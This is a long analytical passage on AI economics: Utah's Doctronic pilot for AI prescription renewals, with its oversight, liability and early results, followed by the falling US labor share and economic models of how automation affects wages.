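AI suppliers are earning money too, though it is hard to tell how much of it is profit. Issue Number One puts the radiology AI market at $14.6 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast that it will grow more than tenfold by 2033. Qure.ai, one of the larger companies, has its products in more than 2,100 American hospitals. Its founder, Prashant Warier, says the company's main selling point is earlier diagnosis rather than reduced workload, so hospitals may be buying its products without expecting to spend less on radiologists.

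Over 1,000 approved products are on the market, so few suppliers are likely to have as much power as the company that sold the only AI for wills in the earlier example. But a hospital that wants to switch may have to test the new software on its own scans first, which gives its current supplier some room to raise prices.

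## Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, whereas American radiologists still sign the reports on scans that AI has read. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions, use AI to renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Doctors check every renewal at first and are later supposed to check only a sample.

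The pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, as Utah's trial of new legal services does. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can agree to temporarily suspend certain rules for an AI company.

### How a renewal works

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, covers about 190 drugs, most of them for common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list also includes birth control pills, blood thinners and melatonin, which is sold without a prescription in the US. It excludes injections and controlled substances such as opioids. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose.

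A patient opens a free account, learns that the service uses AI and proves their identity through an outside company. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads it and checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.

The chatbot then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any lab tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that it came from AI. Otherwise, the case goes to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

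For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor must approve each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, doctors check each decision afterward. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Medical Economics (2026) describes the first threshold as 250 for each class of drug, which would keep doctors approving renewals in advance for much longer.

Medical Economics gives the price as $4 per renewal, which Doctronic expects insurance or a membership plan to cover later. If the AI declines a renewal, the patient gets a free video visit with a doctor, for which Doctronic normally charges $39.

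### The rules Utah suspended

Only licensed professionals may prescribe drugs in Utah. The state's licensing division has agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's AI renewals, or the telehealth rules that a chatbot cannot meet. The prescription still lists a human doctor as its author. The division has also promised not to discipline that doctor for relying on the AI if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This weakens the accountability that a license is supposed to provide.

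Injured patients can still sue, because the agreement doesn't change their legal remedies. But Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who paid $4 a month, the limit would have been $200. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists clearer terms on liability among the changes to the pilot.

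Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, still finds the contract unclear about who is responsible for an AI prescribing error, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, she points out that courts have heard few such claims. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, which should make it easier for an injured patient to collect compensation.

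### Who oversees the pilot

The AI office can waive a rule only with the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Here that agency was the licensing division, which the state medical board only advises. Utah's doctors therefore had no veto like the one North Carolina's dentists once used against teeth-whitening businesses.

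A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the program, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic sends the office monthly reports, and the office can cancel the pilot at any time. Doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before the launch, and the state has since set up an advisory group that includes clinicians.

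The FDA could claim a role because it regulates software that directly affects medical care. Doctronic argues that its AI practices medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had asked the FDA for permission, and some experts think the company needs it. The FDA has authorized no AI chatbot, but under the current administration it has signaled a hands-off approach. That approach is a choice about enforcement, and no court has ruled that the FDA lacks authority here. The agency demanded far more evidence from IDx-DR, the software that checks eye photographs without a doctor. Utah cannot waive federal law, so a change in federal policy could still stop the pilot.

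### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20, 2026, asking it to suspend the program immediately. Some press reports date the request to March, when the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, explained the pilot at a board meeting. The members argued that every refill requires a new review of the dose, side effects and the patient's other drugs, and complained that they had learned of the program only after it had started. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, said they found out from the news.

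The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. They also objected that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting.

National doctors' groups sided with the board. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine requires "judgment, context, and accountability" and that patients are at risk when doctors do not properly oversee clinical decisions. The association wants AI to support doctors, not replace them. In June the American College of Physicians opposed any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

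The state's best reply is that ordinary refills often get little scrutiny. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill based only on the pharmacy's records. Doctors' offices often approve refill requests in batches without looking closely at recent tests. Requiring Doctronic to use full medical records would hold it to a standard that these refills do not meet. It would also exclude some of the people Doctronic is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

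The office concedes in the same memo that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist talks to the customer and may know them, and an emergency doctor examines the patient. Missing records matter most for the long-term conditions Doctronic treats. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone taking a blood pressure drug, and the chatbot cannot. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) adds that the patient's own doctor receives no alert about a renewal.

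The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video visit, without requiring either. It argued that the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine lab tests. Yet in the same memo it proposed blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that campaigns for AI in medicine, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have money at stake, but that does not explain the board's warnings about particular drugs. The state acted on those warnings by removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats that its own reviewers had allowed, and proposing extra screening questions for patients on blood thinners.

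### What the first results measure

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's referrals and found the rest too cautious.

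These figures are encouraging but weaker than they look. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not detect an illness the patient forgot to mention. A second doctor reviewed a renewal only when the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The state has since ordered an independent review.

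Even a 3% rate of doubtful renewals matters once doctors check only a sample. If the AI approves 1,000 renewals in the final phase and the early rate holds, there would be about 30 that neither doctor would have approved without more information. A 5–10% sample would probably include only one to three of those 30.

The other study that Doctronic cites compared its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care video consultations. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Company staff wrote the study, which tested diagnosis, not renewals.

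About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had heard of no serious safety incident, according to *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its public page on the pilot. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks they pose little danger to ordinary users. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

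Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but he wants AI to meet common standards comparable to the training and exams required of doctors. Utah is considering something similar. One idea in its slides is to license AI like a physician, with training that the FDA evaluates and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

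In August, seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor approves every order. Either few patients had used it or the state was in no hurry. By then the state and the medical board had formed a joint working group. In October Utah announced more health pilots, covering work such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still counted Doctronic among the pilots on October 9. Doctronic's original 12 months ran out later that month. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year, but none had been announced by early December.

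### Other states and Congress

Utah's second renewal pilot, run by Legion Health, covers some psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes antipsychotics and requires the AI to pass a patient to a human at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services permanently. Many of the bills are based on a Cicero Institute template.

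Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would let AI developers get waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. A federal waiver could matter more than a state one, because states cannot suspend the FDA's rules.

Other laws protect human professionals. Since January 2026, Oregon has barred any "nonhuman entity" from using a nursing title, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. Much like certification, this protects the title rather than the work. Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from providing therapy. Utah regulates mental health chatbots instead of banning them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check*.

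### Who would gain from automatic renewals

Patients without a regular doctor have the most to gain, since a new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Someone whose doctor already approves refills after a phone call would gain little. Patients on several drugs could pay more. If Doctronic charges for each drug, renewing three drugs every 30 days would cost $144 a year, almost as much as four of its video visits.

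Doctronic and the state both stress that some 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicine. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's cofounder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he counts people who cannot afford the drug in that share. Easier renewals could therefore prevent only some of those roughly 37,500 deaths. A simpler remedy is for doctors to renew prescriptions for a full year at a time. Doctronic's own proposal cites an American Medical Association article on how this can save them two hours a day.

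Many doctors would be glad to give up this work, because approving a refill usually earns them no separate fee. They would lose income only where a renewal now requires a paid visit. Most Utah counties are short of primary care doctors, so other patients would probably fill those appointments. Telehealth doctors who sell short renewal visits, including Doctronic's own, are at greater risk of losing income.

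Insurers would pay for fewer visits but more drugs. They would save money overall if patients who take their medicine stay out of the hospital, but the pilot has not yet measured whether this happens.

Doctronic's own gain depends on how often a doctor has to step in. Suppose a doctor's check takes five minutes and costs $10, and every request brings in $4. In the first phase the company loses $6 per request before any other cost. In the final phase, if doctors check 10% of approved renewals and every case that the AI passes on,

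cost of doctors per request = (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28) × $10 = $3.52

That leaves $0.48 for computing, identity checks and insurance. If the AI stopped referring the cases that doctors thought it was too cautious to handle itself, about $1.26 would be left. Patients would also wait less, so both they and the company would benefit. The company could save more by referring even fewer cases, but patients would then bear more of the risk. Adam Oskowitz, the other cofounder, has said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Boyd's office says it is in no rush for that to happen.

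Competition could push the $4 fee down, but a company needs its own agreement with the state before it can offer AI renewals. The waiver therefore works rather like a license, giving the first AI companies some protection from rivals. According to the state's slides, there are about 40 proposals for new pilots. If Utah approves several that cover the same drugs, patients are more likely to get the savings.

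## Income in the United States during the AI boom

AI has become large enough to affect US national statistics. The government's quarterly figures on output, pay and profits show how workers and owners of capital are dividing the country's income while companies spend heavily on data centers, but they are much less useful for identifying the causes.

### Growth, pay and profits in 2026

US GDP, adjusted for inflation, grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) attributes the faster growth mainly to investment and government spending.

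Workers' pay has not kept up with what they produce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.4% higher than a year earlier. Hourly pay and benefits rose 4.2%, but only 0.7% after inflation. In the third quarter alone, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, while total hours worked did not grow. Quarterly productivity figures are volatile and often revised, and the first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%.

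Profits grew much faster than pay. BEA reports that corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) uses an earlier estimate of the second-quarter increase, $400.9 billion, and gives it as 9%. Profits were therefore roughly $4.5 trillion a year in the first quarter and about 13% higher by the third.

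When output per hour grows faster than hourly pay, the labor share falls:

labor share = real pay per hour ÷ real output per hour

The formula is exact only if the same price index is used to adjust both figures for inflation. With the past year's growth rates, the formula multiplies the labor share by 1.007 ÷ 1.024 ≈ 0.983, which would lower a share of 53.6% to 52.7%. BLS reports a labor share of 52.7% for the third quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947.

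### Two measures of what workers get

A second figure, employee pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, has attracted more attention because it fell below half. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the first year under 50% since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total that people, companies and governments receive from production in the country, including pay, profits, rent, interest and some taxes. In theory it equals GDP, now about $33 trillion.

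The 49.6% figure covers the whole economy, including government offices, charities, farms and housing, but its measure of pay leaves out self-employed people. The 52.7% figure covers only nonfarm businesses and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work. If a lawyer closes a solo practice and takes a job at a firm for the same income, the first figure rises and the second should hardly change.

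For the same reason, the 49.6% is a poor guide to very long trends. In 1929 many Americans were farmers or shopkeepers who worked for themselves, and the measure counts none of their income as pay. Employees have since become a much larger part of the workforce, which pushed the ratio up and hid part of labor's decline.

Hourly pay rose slightly after inflation, so neither number means that the average worker is getting poorer. Still, one percentage point of gross domestic income is about $330 billion a year, or some $2,000 for each of roughly 160 million workers.

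### A decline that began before AI

Labor's share of income was falling long before chatbots. It stayed at roughly 60–65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that the share peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been 54–57% since 2010.

| Quarter | Labor share, nonfarm business |
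|---|---|
| Late 1960 | 66.2% |
| Early 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

Workers' share of output has fallen by about 11 percentage points since 2000, when it was 63.9%. If workers still received that share of today's output, their pay would be about 21% higher. The comparison is approximate because the 2000 figure comes from a 2017 BLS article, and BLS revises its past data.

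At least six points of that 11-point fall had happened by the early 2010s. The fall since ChatGPT's release is probably no more than about four points, and AI can have caused only part of that.

Economists have long disagreed about what caused the earlier decline in labor's share, and housing is one explanation. The national accounts treat homeowners as landlords who pay rent to themselves, so higher housing costs raise capital income even when companies gain nothing. Matthew Rognlie found in a 2015 paper that housing accounted for the entire long-run rise in capital's share, net of depreciation, in large rich countries. Housing helps explain the 49.6% figure but does much less to explain the 52.7% figure, which excludes owner-occupied homes.

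Depreciation is the loss of value as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete. Both measures count it as income, although a company has to spend that money on replacements and cannot pay it to shareholders. Businesses now rely more on software and computers, which lose value faster than buildings do, so a larger share of output goes to replacing them. Statisticians also now treat research and software as investments, which adds to measured output and profits. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng argued in 2020 that this accounting change explains the whole long-run decline.

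Other economists blame market power. A company that faces little competition can charge more than its costs, and the extra goes to its owners. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated in 2020 that the average markup over the cost of producing one more unit rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Economists who count overheads such as marketing as part of that cost find a much smaller rise.

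These explanations can't all be fully right, since two of them are each meant to explain the entire decline, though they use different measures of it. All of them describe forces that were at work before 2022 and have not stopped.

The recent productivity gains also began too early for AI to explain all of them. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the surprising gains so far predate AI. The BLS figures mostly support him. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. That is well above the 1.5% of 2007–2019 but almost the same as the average of 2.2% since 1947.

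AI is a more plausible cause of the most recent changes. The labor share fell by one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, and Reuters' *US workers' share of GDP skids to fresh record low* (2026) linked the second-quarter drop to output growing faster than wages. But Equitable Growth points out that generative AI arrived at the same time as remote work, more outsourcing and high interest rates, which makes AI's effect very hard to isolate.

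Even if AI caused most of the recent drop, it may not have done so by replacing workers. A boom in data centers raises profits for a while because of how companies record costs. Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $100 that cost the chipmaker $30 to supply. The chipmaker records a profit of $70 at once. The cloud company spreads its cost over five years, so its profit falls by only $20 in the first year. Their combined profit rises by $50 that year, even if the chips haven't earned anything yet.

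This effect fades. If the cloud company buys the same amount every year, by the fifth year it records $100 of depreciation annually, and the two companies together are $30 worse off unless customers are paying for the AI. Some of the record profits of 2026 therefore probably reflect the speed of construction. The official totals don't separate those profits from the ones that come from savings on labor.

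### Data centers and other investment

In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) argues that data centers hold down wages, beginning with their effect on borrowing. He explains that when the economy is near full employment, there is little spare credit, so companies that want to borrow enormous sums push up interest rates. AI companies keep borrowing anyway, partly because they spend most of their money on chips, which lose value so quickly that the interest matters less. Someone planning a house or a factory that will last for decades is much more likely to give up.

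Krugman finds that, as a share of GDP, investment in computers and software has risen since the start of 2023 while all other business investment has fallen. During the technology boom of the 1990s, the share going to other investment rose too, which he attributes mainly to money from abroad. He sees no comparable inflow this time.

In *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, Krugman (2026) uses an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that a 200-megawatt AI data center costs about $8.2 billion. Once running, the center employs 50 to 150 people. The American economy has about $700,000 of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets per worker, so the same money invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs.

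Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centers through 2032. Dividing by $700,000 gives

$10 trillion ÷ $700,000 per worker ≈ 14 million workers

Krugman roughly estimates that this capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have elsewhere. He expects the effect to appear in wages, not in unemployment.

Suppose employers hire 1% more people for every 1% that wages fall. Ten million people are about 6% of American workers, so for employers to hire that many more, wages in 2032 would have to be about 6% lower than without the boom. That would take around one percentage point off wage growth each year. Real hourly pay grew by only 0.7% in the past year, so a loss of that size could wipe out a worker's annual raise.

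In June Krugman was still skeptical that AI would hurt labor much, but the scale of the spending changed his mind. I think the direction of his argument is plausible but the ten million figure is too high.

Other investment may have been weak even without the spending on data centers. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, well before the period Krugman examines, and remote work had already reduced the need for offices. If half the money now going into data centers would never have gone into other American projects, job losses are half as large.

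Foreigners may also be financing more of the boom than Krugman allows. BEA reports that imports rose and exports fell in the third quarter. A country that buys more from abroad than it sells has to borrow the difference or sell assets to foreigners, so a wider gap usually means more foreign financing. One quarter is weak evidence, but Krugman wrote before these figures came out.

The average of $700,000 per worker also hides big differences. Fixed assets in the national accounts include houses, and a finished house provides almost no jobs. Krugman says housing construction and manufacturing are losing the most. When data centers displace new houses, builders lose work and buyers face higher prices, but few permanent jobs disappear. More permanent jobs could be lost than the average suggests when data centers displace factories.

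His count also leaves out jobs outside the data center. The factories that use a power station's electricity employ many more people than the station does. Hospitals, law firms and software companies use the AI that data centers run, and may hire more or fewer people because of it.

Comparing pay across occupations is one way to test the argument. Pay should weaken first in the occupations most exposed to AI if AI mainly replaces tasks, but in all occupations if data centers reduce the demand for labor everywhere. In the ADP payroll records, base pay has grown at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed jobs, which fits Krugman's data center account slightly better. It also fits many older explanations for slow wage growth.

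### Who keeps the time that AI saves

National totals cannot show how a particular firm and its employees divide the gains. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied this directly in Denmark in a 2025 working paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI was likely to affect, including software developers, accountants and legal professionals.

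Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to government records of each person's earnings and hours. They compared how earnings changed after ChatGPT's release for chatbot users and non-users. Because people who choose to use chatbots may differ from non-users in other ways, they also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Only 3–7% of that gain reached them as higher earnings, which amounts to

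0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.1% to 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.2% of pay

or $70 to $150 a year for someone who earns $70,000. The rest went to employers, to clients or into work that nobody measured.

The Danish evidence is stronger than a national trend because it follows individual people and has a comparison group. But the survey covers early chatbots, before AI agents could finish long tasks alone. If AI lowers pay for everyone in an occupation, comparing users with nonusers won't show the loss. Danish employers and unions also negotiate much of the country's pay collectively, which may slow any change.

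### Whether AI suppliers keep the gains

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, described two possible futures in a speech at Yale in November. If AI companies continue to compete, AI could become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", much as the internet did, and small businesses could buy skills that they cannot afford now. If a handful of companies win, more of the income will go to their owners. IANS's *Fed's Barr warns AI could widen wealth gap* (2026) reports his view that competition has kept access relatively broad so far.

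The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of a given level of AI ability was falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. A user satisfied with last year's model could therefore get the same work done for a small fraction of the cost. Users who always buy the newest model save less, and AI agents can use far more computing per task than chatbots do.

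Open-weight models limit what suppliers can charge. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own or rented computers. The best of them are now about three months behind the best public models. In the earlier example, the sole supplier of AI for wills could charge $800, because its product saved a lawyer four hours at $200 an hour. Now suppose a free model saves three and a half hours, worth $700, and costs $10 to run, leaving the lawyer $690 better off. The lawyer will pay for the better product only if it leaves them at least as well off, so its price cannot exceed $800 − $690 = $110. The supplier's profit per will falls from $790 to $100.

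A three-month lead is worth more in some work than in others. A company in a billion-dollar lawsuit may pay a great deal for a slightly better argument, but someone who needs a simple will has no reason to. AI suppliers can also make it hard for customers to leave by building their AI into customers' records and daily routines, as other software companies do. And free models will remain available only as long as someone is willing to pay to train them and give them away.

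Running any model requires chips, and competition among chipmakers is weaker. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a profit of $73 billion on sales of $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion. Both companies have grown enormously since, so these figures describe only the early part of the boom. They show that an AI company's revenue can go to its suppliers without the company making a profit.

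Memory makers have gained as well. Krugman notes that demand from data centers has sharply raised chip prices, which hurts carmakers and buyers of personal computers. Some people therefore pay higher prices because of the AI boom even though they don't use AI.

The cost of data centers gives a rough idea of what AI suppliers will eventually have to charge. If a campus costs $8.2 billion and its owner wants the money back in five years, it has to bring in at least $1.6 billion a year, plus enough to cover electricity, wages and any profit. Employing 100 people at $150,000 each would cost $15 million a year, less than 1% of that revenue. Chip designers and AI researchers earn some of the rest, but when a law firm spends a dollar on AI instead of its own staff, a much smaller share of it will usually go to workers.

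For investors across the industry to recover $10 trillion over roughly seven years, users would have to pay at least about $1.4 trillion a year. Fan and Nguyen value all the time that people now save with AI at $2.7 trillion, so suppliers would have to collect more than half of that value. Unless AI becomes far more useful, as Amodei expects, many of these investments will lose money.

Users could benefit from investors' losses if suppliers build too much capacity and then compete to fill it by offering cheap AI. Krugman warns against assuming that companies know what they are doing, and cites the $80 billion that Meta spent on its virtual world, the metaverse. But a collapse would leave fewer suppliers, and the survivors could find it easier to raise prices.

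So far, users seem to have benefited from competition among AI suppliers, and chipmakers have benefited greatly from the suppliers' spending. These users are often employers such as law firms, not the firms' clients.

### Who owns the companies

Higher profits matter more for inequality because share ownership is so unequal. The Federal Reserve estimates that at the end of 2024, the richest 1% of households held about half of the company shares and mutual funds owned by American households, by value. The richest 10% held nearly nine-tenths, and the poorer half held about 1%.

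Krugman (2026) argues that gaps in earnings widened most between 1980 and 2000, and that since then, especially in recent years, the gains have gone mainly to a small group who live off what they own. Many well-paid professionals also have substantial savings, so they receive income from both work and ownership. A graduate who cannot find a first job as a developer usually has neither a high salary nor shares.

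Pensions spread ownership more widely than these figures suggest, because the Federal Reserve counts workplace retirement accounts separately. Its 2022 survey of household finances found that 58% of families owned some shares, directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but only 21% owned any directly. Slightly more than half of families had a retirement account, with a typical balance of about $87,000.

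A balance of that size offers limited protection against a falling labor share. Suppose a worker earns $70,000 and has $87,000 in a retirement account, half of it in shares. If rising profits lift share prices by 10%, the worker gains $4,350 once. If the labor share falls from about 50% of national income to 49%, and national income stays the same, average pay falls by 2%. The worker then loses $1,400 a year, which outweighs the gain after a little more than three years. Someone with the same pay cut and $1 million in shares would gain $100,000, enough to cover the lost pay for decades.

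Employers that offer traditional pensions, which still cover many teachers and other public employees, promise a fixed income in retirement, and a pension fund invests in shares to pay for it. When those shares rise, the pension usually stays the same. The gain goes first to the employer, who can contribute less, or to taxpayers when the employer is public.

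## Models and forecasts of much wider automation

Workers' share of American income has fallen for decades, but hourly pay has still risen after inflation. If AI does most professional work, pay could keep rising as workers' share falls, or pay could fall too. Economists have modeled both outcomes. The results depend mainly on how much work only people can do and who owns the machines.

### A smaller share of a larger output

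Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. Autor wrote the paper with B. N. Kausik, an independent researcher. They rearrange the formula for the labor share to give the average hourly wage:

*w* = λ × (*Y* ÷ *L*)

The wage *w* equals the labor share λ times output *Y*, divided by the hours people work, *L*. Automation lowers λ, but it also raises output per hour if firms have plenty of capital for the automated tasks. The wage rises if the second effect is larger.

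Autor and Kausik prove that the labor share at which wages peak depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. An economy with a labor share above that level can automate further and raise its average wage. To find out where real economies stand, they use a standard production function:

*Y* = *A* × (α*K*^ρ + (1 − α)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is capital, *A* is the level of technology, and α is the share of tasks that capital does. The number ρ measures how easily capital replaces labor. The American data give a value close to zero, and in that case the formula simplifies to

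output per hour = *A* × *k*^(1 − λ)

where *k* is capital per hour of work. Suppose *k* is $200 and automation cuts the labor share from 60% to 54%. Output per hour grows by a factor of 200^0.06 ≈ 1.37, and the wage by a factor of 0.9 × 1.37 ≈ 1.24. Workers receive a smaller share and earn 24% more per hour.

Autor and Kausik apply their method to American data from 1954 to 2019 and to data since 1995 from Japan and ten European countries. In all twelve countries, they find that the labor share is above the level at which wages peak, so a fall in the labor share would raise wages. The effect is smallest in Italy and largest in Denmark. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labor share, say from 60% to 59.4%, raises the average wage by 2.4%. They estimate that the falling labor share produced about 16% of American wage growth over the period. In the other countries, the labor share rose slightly,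 which held wage growth back by about 6%.

The theorem is sound, but the estimates are much less reliable. The formula holds *A* fixed while the labor share changes, and what that assumption means depends on the units used to measure capital. If capital is measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is 0.2, and the same fall in the labor share lowers output per hour by 9% and the wage by 18%, although the economy is the same. Autor and Kausik use single dollars and euros. With $200 of capital per hour and a labor share of 62%, the simplified formula alone gives an effect of about 2.3%, very close to their 2.4%. The American result therefore seems to come more from the formula than from the history of wages.

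The argument also assumes that companies compete and that the labor share falls because of new technology or additional capital. Autor and Kausik accept that if companies lower it by using market power, wages simply fall. The sole supplier of AI for wills in the earlier example is such a case.

Even a correct estimate would cover only the average wage. Suppose a town has ten workers, where nine earn $60,000 a year and one, a lawyer, earns $200,000. The average is $74,000. AI then raises the pay of the nine to $75,000, while the lawyer loses the practice and takes a job at $100,000. Average pay rises to $77,500, although the lawyer's pay has halved. If the lawyer stops working instead, the average among the nine remaining workers is $75,000, still higher than before.

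### How easily AI replaces people

The effect on wages depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between labor and AI. This is the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI relative to labor when AI's relative price falls by 1%. At zero, firms need the two in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At very high values, firms can replace one with the other almost freely.

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out how much each 1% increase in AI capital changes the wage:

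change in wage = (1 − α) × *s* − (1 − 1/σ) × *s*

In this model, α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital, such as buildings, and Wabenga Yango sets it at 0.33. AI's share of the combined income of labor and AI is *s*, about 0.21, and σ is the elasticity. The first term is the productivity effect and the second is displacement.

If σ is 2, a 10% increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4% and the wage by 0.35%, and lowers the labor share by 1%. The labor share falls whenever σ is above 1, but the wage falls only when σ is above 1/α, or about 3. Between those values, workers earn more, but part of their share of output goes to the owners of AI. If σ is 5, the same increase in AI capital would lower the wage by about 0.3%.

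Wabenga Yango considers elasticities of substitution above 3 implausible because most estimates for capital and labor lie between 0.4 and 0.7, and the high ones reach about 1.3. Those estimates reflect machines that did a limited range of tasks. A law firm could not replace an associate with a photocopier, however cheap photocopiers became. An AI system that researches, drafts and checks a contract is a much closer substitute, and the elasticity probably rises as AI improves. The range from 1 to 3 may therefore describe the next few years better than a world in which AI does most professional work.

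### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the move to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. As computing power grows, machines can do harder tasks. The tasks complement each other, as researching and arguing a case do, so a shortage of one limits total output.

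As long as machines cannot do many of the tasks, people concentrate on those, and more machines make their work more valuable. Eventually too few human-only tasks remain to keep everyone busy. Some people then have to do work that machines also do, and competition among workers pushes all wages down to what a machine would earn for the same work. This happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

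(*K* ÷ *L*) ÷ (1 + *K* ÷ *L*)

If the economy has as much capital as labor, measured in units that do equal amounts of work, the threshold is one half. With ten times as much capital, it is 10/11, or 91%. In one example with that much capital, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. Rising wages early in automation are therefore weak evidence of how wages will change later.

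More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all | They grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before year 20 |
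| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
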